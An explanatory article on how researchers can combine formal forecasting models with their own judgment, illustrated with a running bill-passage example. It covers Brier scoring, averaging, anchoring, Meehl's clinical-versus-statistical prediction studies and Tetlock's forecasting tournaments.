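# How researchers should combine formal forecasting models with their own intuitions

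## Models, intuitions and what it means to combine them

Forecasting means estimating what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster can run data through an explicit calculation or weigh the evidence by judgment, and many do both. In *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, Armstrong and Collopy (1998) reviewed research on combining the two and found 47 empirical studies, nearly all published since 1985. In one survey they cite, of forecasters at 96 US corporations, about 45% said they always adjusted their statistical forecasts by judgment, and 9% said they never did.

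The two methods fail in different ways. A statistical method always gives the same forecast from the same data, but it uses nothing outside those data. An expert may know about a strike, a new law or a planned price change that does not yet appear in any data series. But experts also see patterns in random movements, and some want a particular outcome. Older research therefore compares formulas with experts to find out which predicts better. The question here is what a researcher should do with both forecasts.

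### Three kinds of forecast

A formal model is an explicit rule or calculation that turns stated inputs into a forecast the same way each time. A regression, for example, estimates from past cases how strongly each factor went with the outcome, then applies those estimates to the new case. A trend extrapolation continues the pattern in a quantity's past values, using no other data. A simulation runs a set of equations many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the share of runs that end in a given result serves as its probability. Some models combine these types. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, adds equations for forces that might change the trend, and runs simulations under many settings.

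An intuitive forecast is one a person makes by weighing considerations in their head before using the model's output. It may rest on years of reading or on a quick impression. Psychologists have described some of the shortcuts involved. In a survey of the field in *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) give the example of a teacher who predicts an exam mark from attendance at voluntary revision classes: a student who came to 15 of the 20 classes will probably get 75%. The teacher chooses attendance because it seems to represent ability, then uses the attendance rate as the predicted mark.

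An all-things-considered forecast is the final forecast, made after weighing the model, intuition and any other evidence. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project published both model outputs and all-things-considered forecasts. With one forecaster's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 an AI system would be able to replace a leading AI company's human programmers, and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought this was too confident, partly because a model can leave out things that nobody has thought of, and lowered the final figures to 60% and 80%. A reader who saw only the 60% could not tell how much of it came from the model. Epoch AI, another research group, sorts AI forecasts into model-based and judgment-based in its review, and warns that the weights its staff gave them are not necessarily the staff's all-things-considered views.

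### The judgment inside the model

A formal model still contains human judgment. Someone has to decide what to measure. In Armstrong and Collopy's example, a forecaster of airline traffic might count the people who fly, their trips or their boardings, by the week or by the year. Someone also has to choose the type of model and the factors that go into it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that these choices may matter particularly for more complex methods, including machine learning. The inputs are often judgments too. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

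These choices can reverse a forecast. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted a bet from Julian Simon, who held that the real price of any natural resource would not rise. Ehrlich picked five metals, including chromium, and a period of ten years. Armstrong and Collopy later ran two models on the chromium series. The first, a standard smoothing method, projects the recent trend forward, and it forecast a sharp rise because prices had been climbing. The second requires the user to specify which way the long-run causes push the series. Armstrong and Collopy chose "decay", because better prospecting, cheaper extraction and new substitutes tend to bring metal prices down, and this model forecast a short rise followed by a long fall. Simon won the bet on all five metals. The case is a weak test of accuracy, because the second method dates from 1992, after the outcome of the bet was known. But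 both models used the same price history, and their forecasts differed because of a judgment about which trend would last.

When a model and an intuition disagree, the conflict is usually between two sets of judgments rather than between fact and opinion. The model's advantage is that its judgments are written down, so other people can check them, or change one and see how the answer changes.

### A running example

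Suppose the question is whether a certain bill will become law by the end of the year. A researcher has fitted a regression to several hundred past bills, using facts such as the number of sponsors and the stages each bill had passed. For this bill the model gives 30%. Before running it, the researcher had followed the debate, thought about the politics and arrived at 60%. There are five things to do with these two numbers:

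- Follow the model and forecast 30%.
- Ignore the model and forecast 60%.
- Average the two and forecast 45%. A simple average gives each forecast a weight of one half. Other weights are possible, and any final forecast that moves towards the model's number without adopting it is a case of partial deference.
- Adjust the model's output. The researcher starts from 30% and changes it for a stated reason, for instance that party leaders agreed yesterday to hold a vote, a fact the regression does not use. Australia's official tourism forecasts come about this way: as OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* describes, a forecasting unit produces statistical forecasts and committees of experts then adjust them in two rounds.
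- Feed the judgment into the model as an input. The researcher adds a variable for the leaders' support, estimates from past bills how much such support matters, rates this bill on it and runs the regression again. The new output is the forecast.

Researchers can average a model's forecast with their own without explaining why the two differ. To adjust the model's forecast, they have to name something the model lacks and decide how much it should change the forecast. If they instead enter their judgment into the model as an input, the data determine the size of its effect.

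Armstrong and Collopy concluded that judgment helps most as an input to a statistical method, less as a separate forecast, and least as a revision of the method's output. If that is right, the companies in their survey habitually use judgment in the least effective of the three ways. They offer the ranking as a generalisation, though. There were too few studies to pool into one estimate, and many did not report their conditions. The evidence also comes mostly from quantities such as sales and company earnings, so we can only infer how it applies to one-off political questions.

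### Scoring a probability

To compare these options, a forecaster needs a measure of accuracy. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

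For the bill, the scores come out as follows.

| Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model: 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Researcher: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average: 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

Published scores do not all use this scale. Brier's original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so "rain" and "no rain" each contributed and the worst score was 2. Brier's ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Halving these figures converts them to the scale in the table. Petropoulos and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score, which makes higher better. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, uses the version adopted here and advises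 checking that everyone agrees on whether higher or lower scores are better.

Kolassa explains that squaring the gap makes the score "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a researcher thinks the bill has a 60% chance of passing, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 100% gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is much worse. Without squaring, the expected score would be 0.48 for the honest report and 0.40 for the exaggerated one, so the researcher would do better by exaggerating.

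### What averaging guarantees

In both columns of the table the average does better than the midpoint of the two separate scores. If the bill passes, that midpoint is (0.49 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.325, and the average scores 0.3025. If the bill fails, the midpoint is 0.225 and the average scores 0.2025. The gain is 0.0225 either way, and this follows from the algebra of squares. For any two forecasts p and q and any outcome o:

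((p + q)/2 − o)² = ½(p − o)² + ½(q − o)² − ¼(p − q)²

The last term is a quarter of the squared distance between the forecasts, here 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225. It does not depend on the outcome, and it is zero only when the two forecasts agree. So whenever the forecasts differ, a researcher who has no idea which to trust will expect a better score from averaging them than from tossing a coin to choose one.

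The formula also shows why combining two different forecasts can improve accuracy more than combining two similar ones. In a study of corporate earnings at 96 firms, which Armstrong and Collopy re-analysed, combining analysts' judgments with statistical forecasts cut the average percentage error by 5.2%. Combining two statistical methods cut it by 2.1%, and combining two sets of analysts by only 0.6%.

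On a single yes-or-no question, one of the two forecasts always scores better than their average, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and one forecast is always closer to it than the midpoint. If the bill passes, for example, the researcher's 60% scores 0.16, while the 45% average scores 0.30, nearly double the penalty. Over many bills like this one, the average has the best expected score of the three if between 37.5% and 52.5% of them pass, with the model's forecast best below that range and the researcher's best above it.

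Over a set of questions, the average can beat both the model and the researcher. If the model gives 60% and the researcher 30% on a second bill, and both bills pass, each forecaster has a mean score of 0.325, while the average scores 0.3025 on each bill. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) summarises 30 comparisons using real data, in which equal-weight averages had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical component, with a range from 3% to 24%. The averages were sometimes more accurate than the best component, but only under ideal conditions.

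### Double counting and anchoring

Two mistakes can spoil any of these combinations. The first is double counting, in which one piece of evidence moves the final forecast twice because both the model and the intuition already include it. Suppose an ice-cream shop's ordering software uses the weather forecast. A hot Saturday is coming, so the software raises the order from 200 tubs to 260. The owner then raises it to 320 because of the heat, which the software has already taken into account. Petropoulos and colleagues list such adjustments among the interventions likely to do damage.

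Anchoring happens when a number people have seen pulls their estimates towards it more than it deserves as evidence. *Human judgment*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, gives an example from stock planning. A shop may aim to stock enough to meet demand 95% of the time, and all its staff know that target. When asked for a median forecast of next month's demand, they drift towards the higher figure needed to meet the target, even though the target is not evidence of how much customers will buy.

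Double counting means using the same evidence twice, and a forecaster can do it even when the facts are correct. Anchoring means that seeing a number, even an irrelevant one, pulls the forecaster's estimate toward it. Both can produce the same forecast for the bill. Suppose the model's forecast is 30%, and would have been 20% if the bill had not cleared its committee. One researcher adds ten points to the 30% because the bill cleared its committee, which the model has already counted, and ends at 40%. Another would have reached 60% unaided, but sees the model's output first and then offers 40% as an independent opinion. To avoid these errors, the first researcher needed a list of what the model uses, and the second needed to write down an estimate before seeing the output.

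A decent model's output is evidence and ought to shift the forecast, so moving towards it is not in itself anchoring. But an anchored forecaster has already shifted without recording it. If the second researcher now averages 40% with the model's 30%, intending to weight intuition and model equally, the result is 35%, which is five-sixths of the way from the researcher's unaided 60% to the model's number.

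## When to follow the formula: studies of statistical rules against expert judgment

The simplest of the five options for the bill is to forecast the model's 30% and drop the 60%. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts for about a century, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well. That record supports using the model's forecast even though the researcher has followed the debate and the regression uses none of it.

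### Meehl's question

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about predicting such things as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would do well at law school. A clinician can make these predictions by reading the file, talking to the person and forming an opinion, or a clerk can make them by putting the facts into a formula or looking up how similar people fared in the past. Meehl asked which method is more accurate when both start from the same information.

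Studies of statistical rules against expert judgment compare two ways of combining facts, and either way can use any kind of fact. A formula can include an interviewer's impression as a rating, and a psychiatrist can interpret test scores intuitively. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, and its designer, Wittman, chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%.

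The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, such as age, type of offence and work record, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. The computer scientist Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, against 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. One prison psychiatrist was right in 85% of predictions of success and 30% of predictions of failure, and another in 80% and 51%. Burgess's count was right in 86% and 51%. The count also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

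By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in all of them.

### What later reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, covering outcomes from diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

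In Grove and Meehl's breakdown, which matches the higher figure, formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. A clear difference meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and the formula never had more. The 8 studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common, so they do not point to a field where experts have an edge. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

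Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and expert judgment are equally accurate, the result should count in the formula's favor, because formulas cost less than case conferences. That makes sense for a clinic, but a researcher who already has both forecasts saves nothing by discarding one. When two equally accurate forecasts differ, their average has a better expected score than either alone.

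Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) drew on 67 studies from 56 years of research. In their most rigorous subset, 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht's summary, 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinicians.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared statistical rules with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

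| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Part of the formula's lead could come from overfitting, since weights estimated from one sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not come out ahead on any.

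Some of the older evidence is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined reviews of research on offenders' risk and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of actual predictions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) addresses these problems with a preregistered meta-analysis, whose methods the researchers fixed in advance. Across 31 direct comparisons and 45,673 judgments of risk, the tools' scores still predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

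Experts may do better when they follow a fixed structure. In "structured professional judgment", an evaluator rates a set list of risk factors, then reaches a final view without a formula. Palo Alto University's summary of the recent meta-analyses reports no significant difference between this method and statistical tools. Some of the formula's advantage may therefore come from considering the same relevant facts every time, which a person can also do.

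Most of the exceptions come from medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses a study in which a critical care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the doctor and the system did not have the same information. A later version of the system outperformed doctors' judgment. Other differences between doctors and rules may have little to do with accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that the two probably differ because they set different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A more cautious doctor misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms, without being any better at estimating the risk.

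### Why formulas win

Unlike people, a formula treats the same facts the same way every time. An interviewer may give great weight to one applicant's work history and hardly any to the next one's, and such changes mostly do not reflect real insight.

Kuncel and colleagues use a framework called the lens model to separate the sources of error. It includes three quantities:

- R, the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted combination of the available facts.
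- G, how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with the best one.
- S, how consistently the judge applies that usual weighting.

If the judge has no valid insight beyond the weighted facts, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome is R × G × S. For example, if R is 0.50, G is 0.90 and S is 0.70 (invented values), the best formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.50 and the judge's is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.315.

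Suppose someone replaces the judge with a regression fitted to the judge's past predictions. This model of the judge copies the judge's weights, including the mistaken ones, but applies them the same way every time, so S becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.45. Kuncel and colleagues report that models of judges consistently beat the judges themselves. The calculation assumes that the judge has no insight beyond what the model captures, and studies that measured this insight usually found it to be zero or very small.

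A linear model can predict better than experts even when its weights are not optimal. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) distinguishes "proper" linear models, whose weights give the best prediction of the outcome, from "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen some other way. The simplest improper model weights every factor equally. Dawes found that improper models also predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. In a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reported that even models with random weights predicted better than human judges, and better than models of judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

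Suppose two predictors, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and one should get twice the weight of the other. A score that weights them equally still has a correlation of 0.98 with the properly weighted score. Useful predictors are often correlated, as test scores and school grades are. So a forecaster who knows which predictors matter, and in which direction, can build a respectable formula with very little data. Weights fitted to data are still somewhat better when there are enough cases, as Grove and Meehl report.

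People also react to noise. Much of what decides an outcome can't be known beforehand. Dawes and colleagues give the example of which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of jail. A regression treats such influences as error and keeps its forecasts close to the average, while a person tends to look for a story that explains the case.

A formula can beat the experts and still predict poorly. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners' prospects and researchers followed the parolees for a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with the outcomes. A formula using three facts about the prisoner's record had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak. Following a model often means accepting a forecast close to the base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable past cases, because the available facts do not justify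 a bolder one.

### Letting experts overrule the formula

In practice, experts often see the formula's output and can change it. Dawes and colleagues cite Sawyer's 1966 review and two later experiments in which such experts did worse than the formula alone.

In a 1968 experiment, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts' own judgments were less accurate. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran a similar test with baseball's Most Valuable Player award. They correctly told participants that, among the candidates they would see, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Applying this rule to every question would have given 14 right answers. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and people who knew a lot did even worse, apparently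 because they used the rule less often.

Seeing the formula can still help a weak forecaster. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study in which counsellors made the statistical predictions less accurate by adding their own judgment, but counsellors who predicted poorly on their own improved once they had the statistical table.

Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested overruling in only a few settings. Business forecasters who adjust sales forecasts may know about a promotion or a strike, so their results could differ. The experiments also let people change the model's answer as they liked, rather than averaging two forecasts with fixed weights. A forecaster who has to state a probability can go halfway between 30% and 60%, so such averaging avoids Grove and Meehl's objection to using both methods, which is that a dental school cannot both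 admit and reject an applicant. The studies of overruling are good evidence against revising a model's output by feel, but they do not show whether a fixed average would beat the model.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which anyone would overrule the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare, but the right forecast is now close to zero.

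Grove and Meehl accept this and ask how often experts' exceptions are like it. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 80 and are right about 60 of those. On the other 20, exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right on 8 and the formula on 12, the expert gets 68 correct in total and the formula gets 72. So whenever a formula does better overall, the expert was wrong in most of their disagreements.

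This does not prove that every kind of exception fails. Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements come from the expert's inconsistent weighting rather than from a special fact. Suppose only 5 of the 20 disagreements were deliberate exceptions, and the expert was right on 4 of those 5 and on 4 of the other 15. An expert who followed the formula except in those 5 cases would get 75 right, more than the formula's 72. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggest that experts should overrule a formula only rarely, when the case for doing so is very strong.

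They also explain why the broken leg is so convincing. Anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts stay at home. Most proposed exceptions lack one or both of these features. For the bill, a broken leg would be the dissolution of the legislature in a country where pending bills then lapse, because the dissolution is public and the law determines what happens to the bill. The leaders' agreement to hold a vote is also easy to verify, but bills sometimes lose votes, so the agreement justifies changing the forecast somewhat without settling whether the bill will pass. A feeling that the mood has shifted in the bill's favour can't be readily checked, and such a shift has no well-known effect on whether a bill passes.

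People see too many exceptions to a formula partly because they remember the times an exception would have prevented a mistake and forget the times it would have caused one. After an event, they can also pick out facts that seem to have led to it, without noticing how often the same facts were present without such an event following.

Special facts are also much more common than they seem. At the University of Oregon, Dawes proposed a formula to screen out weak applicants to the graduate programme in psychology. To test it, he told the admissions committee that the screening was in place, but secretly passed on any low-scoring applicant who had a strength outside the grades and test scores. The committee did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant had a comparable strength and better scores. A researcher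 who wants to raise the estimate of the bill's chances because it has an unusually determined sponsor should first ask how many of the failed bills had one too.

### Recht's conditions

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest. The question must have few possible outcomes, the data must be machine-readable, and predictions must be scored only on average.

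To see why, sort all the cases into groups that look identical on the available data. Under Meehl's rules a forecaster has to give every case in a group the same probability, p. If the event happens in a share q of the group, the group's average Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible forecast is the group's own rate. If 30% of the bills with this bill's characteristics pass, a forecaster who gives all of them 30% scores 0.21 on average. One who gives all of them 60% scores 0.30, no matter how much that forecaster knows about politics. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of how to score forecasts determines the best way to make them.

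The argument applies to the best possible rule, which nobody knows in advance. A real model estimates q from past cases, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the cases are few, the data have gaps or the world has changed. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unrevised for decades, although they lose their value within years.

Kuncel and colleagues worry less about change, at least in hiring. Studies decades apart have found much the same components of good management, and a linear model still works when the right weights change, unless some switch from positive to negative. Dawes and colleagues add that modellers can refit a formula as results come in, whereas clinicians rarely find out how their predictions turned out. These answers work well for an employer with a steady flow of applicants, but they help less after an election that changes how a legislature works, when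 there may be only a few new bills to learn from.

Recht also objects to letting formulas make final decisions, because the person affected cares about their own case, not the average. That is a reason to leave the final decision to a judge or doctor, but it does not make their probability estimates more accurate.

### Does a one-off question meet the conditions?

Whether the bill will pass by the end of the year is a yes-or-no question, so it meets the condition about outcomes. Open-ended questions, such as what the legislature will do about housing, do not meet it, and Meehl thought experts were indispensable for them. A researcher can sometimes break one of these into several yes-or-no questions, but the formula cannot be used to choose which ones are worth asking.

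A method's average accuracy matters even for a question that comes up only once, because probabilities apply to single cases too. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers, one holding a single live round and the other five. The prisoner would obviously choose the revolver with one round. A researcher who forecasts regularly also builds up a record over many unrelated questions, and the benefit of a rule for when to trust models will show up across that record.

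Finding comparable cases is harder. The same bill belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of passage: all bills, bills with many sponsors, housing bills in election years. Grove and Meehl discuss the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, and note that "enough" has no sharp boundary. Ten yes-or-no facts divide the cases into 1,024 groups, so several hundred past bills would leave most groups empty. A regression avoids this problem by assuming that each fact has a similar effect across groups, which may be reasonable for ordinary bills. For an event with no close precedent, a modeller has to choose the reference class by judgment, and there is much less reason to expect the formula to do better than an expert.

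The requirement that one-off questions most often fail is that the formula and the expert use the same information. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout include it in their "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do. The researcher's 60% may reflect yesterday's news, which the regression does not include. In many of the studies, experts had extra information and still predicted less accurately than the formula, so extra information alone is not enough to outperform it. But much of that information was background material, such as interview notes and personality scores, that was available for every case and often of little value. News that a vote is now scheduled may be considerably more useful.

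The studies also tested formulas mainly on behaviour and health, where there were many similar cases with known outcomes. Philip Tetlock's work on political experts is more relevant to a question about legislation. A researcher has less reason to trust their own regression than a validated parole scale, because the regression may never have been tested on new cases.

### A checklist for following the model outright

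A forecaster has good reason to adopt the model's number unchanged when all of the following are true:

- The question has a few clearly defined outcomes, and the model predicts that outcome rather than something related to it.
- The model rests on a reasonable number of comparable past cases, and nothing specific suggests that the process has changed since.
- Someone has tested the model on cases that played no part in fitting it.
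- The model already uses the main facts behind the forecaster's intuition, or the forecaster cannot name any important fact that it lacks.
- There is no broken leg, meaning a fact that anyone could verify and whose effect on the outcome is nearly certain.
- The forecaster has no scored record of beating this kind of model when the two disagree.

The list does not include a feeling of confidence. When a clinician felt surer than usual about a case, Meehl's answer was to check how often the clinician had been right when feeling that way.

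The researcher should use the regression's 30% if the regression has predicted new bills well and the researcher's own 60% is based only on the number of sponsors, the stages the bill has passed and a general sense of momentum. But if the 60% is based partly on yesterday's agreement to hold a vote, the model lacks an important fact, and the researcher should not simply follow it.

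## What skilled forecasters gain from models: evidence from forecasting tournaments

Most tests of formulas against experts concern cases that number in the thousands, such as parolees and job applicants. Political forecasters have far fewer cases to learn from, because events like the Syrian civil war happen only once. To compare people and models on political questions, researchers run forecasting tournaments, in which many forecasters answer the same questions and the organisers score their forecasts against the outcomes.

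### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s, when American liberals and conservatives disagreed about where the Soviet Union was heading. As Tetlock recalls in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet both could explain them afterwards. He decided to make experts commit to numerical forecasts beforehand.

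About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's summary in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). In the format Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, for example GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

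Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those from several other methods. One gave each outcome the same chance, and another, a simple extrapolation rule, always predicted more of the same. He also used formal statistical models, which Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, identifies as generalised autoregressive distributed lag models. These estimate how a quantity depends on its own past values and on the past values of other quantities.

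The average expert did slightly better than giving every outcome an equal chance and slightly worse than the extrapolation rule. The statistical models beat everyone. Experts outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor working within their own field made them more accurate. When they said they were 85% sure, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time.

The best experts were those Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted their own forecasts. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, did worse than chance. Gardner and Tetlock write that foxes sometimes beat the extrapolation rule slightly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, takes the published results to mean that no group of experts beat the rule. In both accounts, the statistical models did clearly better than the experts.

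Foxes also learned more from surprises. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much experts should change their minds, based on the odds they stated earlier. Foxes changed their minds by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%.

The experts in the study had trouble beating extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Many reviewers concluded that political expertise is worthless. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, because the study did not show that the experts were no better than chance. When the team scored some old forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.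 The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude, so this is only a hint that expertise helps more in some fields than in others.

The same paper describes a very small formal model that can correct an intuition. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% in any year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one war in T years is then:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

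If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 63.4% (1 − 0.99^100). People who average the yearly figures answer 1%, and people who add them up answer 100%. The forecaster still has to judge the yearly chance, but the formula prevents a mistake in calculating the century figure from it.

### The Good Judgment Project

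From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger tournament. Five university teams forecast hundreds of events, from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

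*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project had no statistical models for most of the questions. Civil wars, for example, are hard to model because they are rare and differ from one another, and researchers still argue about whether some truces count as the end of fighting. The project is therefore evidence about what good forecasters do with simple statistics, but it doesn't show how they would have fared against a good regression.

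After each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group to become "superforecasters" and work together. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Some people will reach the top 2% in a single season by luck, but luck alone would not produce a rate that high.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the pooled forecasts of superforecasters with those of larger crowds on 136 questions from the final season. One pair of crowds worked in teams and stated probabilities, while the other traded in prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast.

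| Method | Superforecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Team forecasts | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| Prediction markets | 0.173 | 0.215 |

These are Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale. On the scale used for the bill, which halves these scores, the gap between the two kinds of team is about 0.024. A forecaster gains about as much by averaging 30% and 60% instead of picking one at random. The superforecasters led by this much even though the other crowds were more than three times as large.

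Almost all of the superforecaster teams' lead came from discrimination, meaning how well their forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. They scored 0.44 on discrimination, against 0.37 for the other teams. Both kinds of team were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Atanasov and colleagues put the calibration error at 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the others. Someone who gives the same accurate base rate every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the superforecasters must have been adding something to their base rates.

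Kokotajlo summarises the method that Tetlock recommends, based on how superforecasters work:

1. Break the question into parts that are easier to estimate.
2. Start from a base rate, which Tetlock calls the outside view.
3. Adjust cautiously for the details of this case, which is the inside view.
4. Look for other people's views and for arguments against your own.
5. Combine the resulting estimates, and revise them as news arrives.

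The best forecasters usually revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. Small revisions can add up to a large change. For example, a forecaster who raises their estimate of a bill's chance of passing by three percentage points after each of ten favourable events has raised it by 30 points in total.

Some of this advice has experimental support. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training that covered reference classes (groups of comparable cases), averaging the predictions of models and experts, and common biases. Each year the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones. Forecasters also labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and only reference classes were associated with better accuracy. Kokotajlo wonders whether the questions with good reference classes were easier, and we can't tell from the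 labels.

Mellers and colleagues also asked why training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters improved accuracy. More than half of the improvement came from a fall in noise, the random variation in people's judgments, although the researchers had expected these measures to work mainly by reducing biases and helping people find information. Consistency is also one of the main reasons formulas beat experts, so these forecasters improved partly by becoming more like formulas.

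### Is a base rate already a model?

A base rate is about the simplest formal model, because anyone who counts the same past cases gets the same answer. A forecaster who starts with a base rate and then adjusts it already partly defers to a model, even if they call the result their own judgment.

People can still disagree about which cases to count. Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this "reference class tennis" and argues that a good theory of how something works can predict better than any base rate. Superforecasters often use several reference classes and combine the results, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

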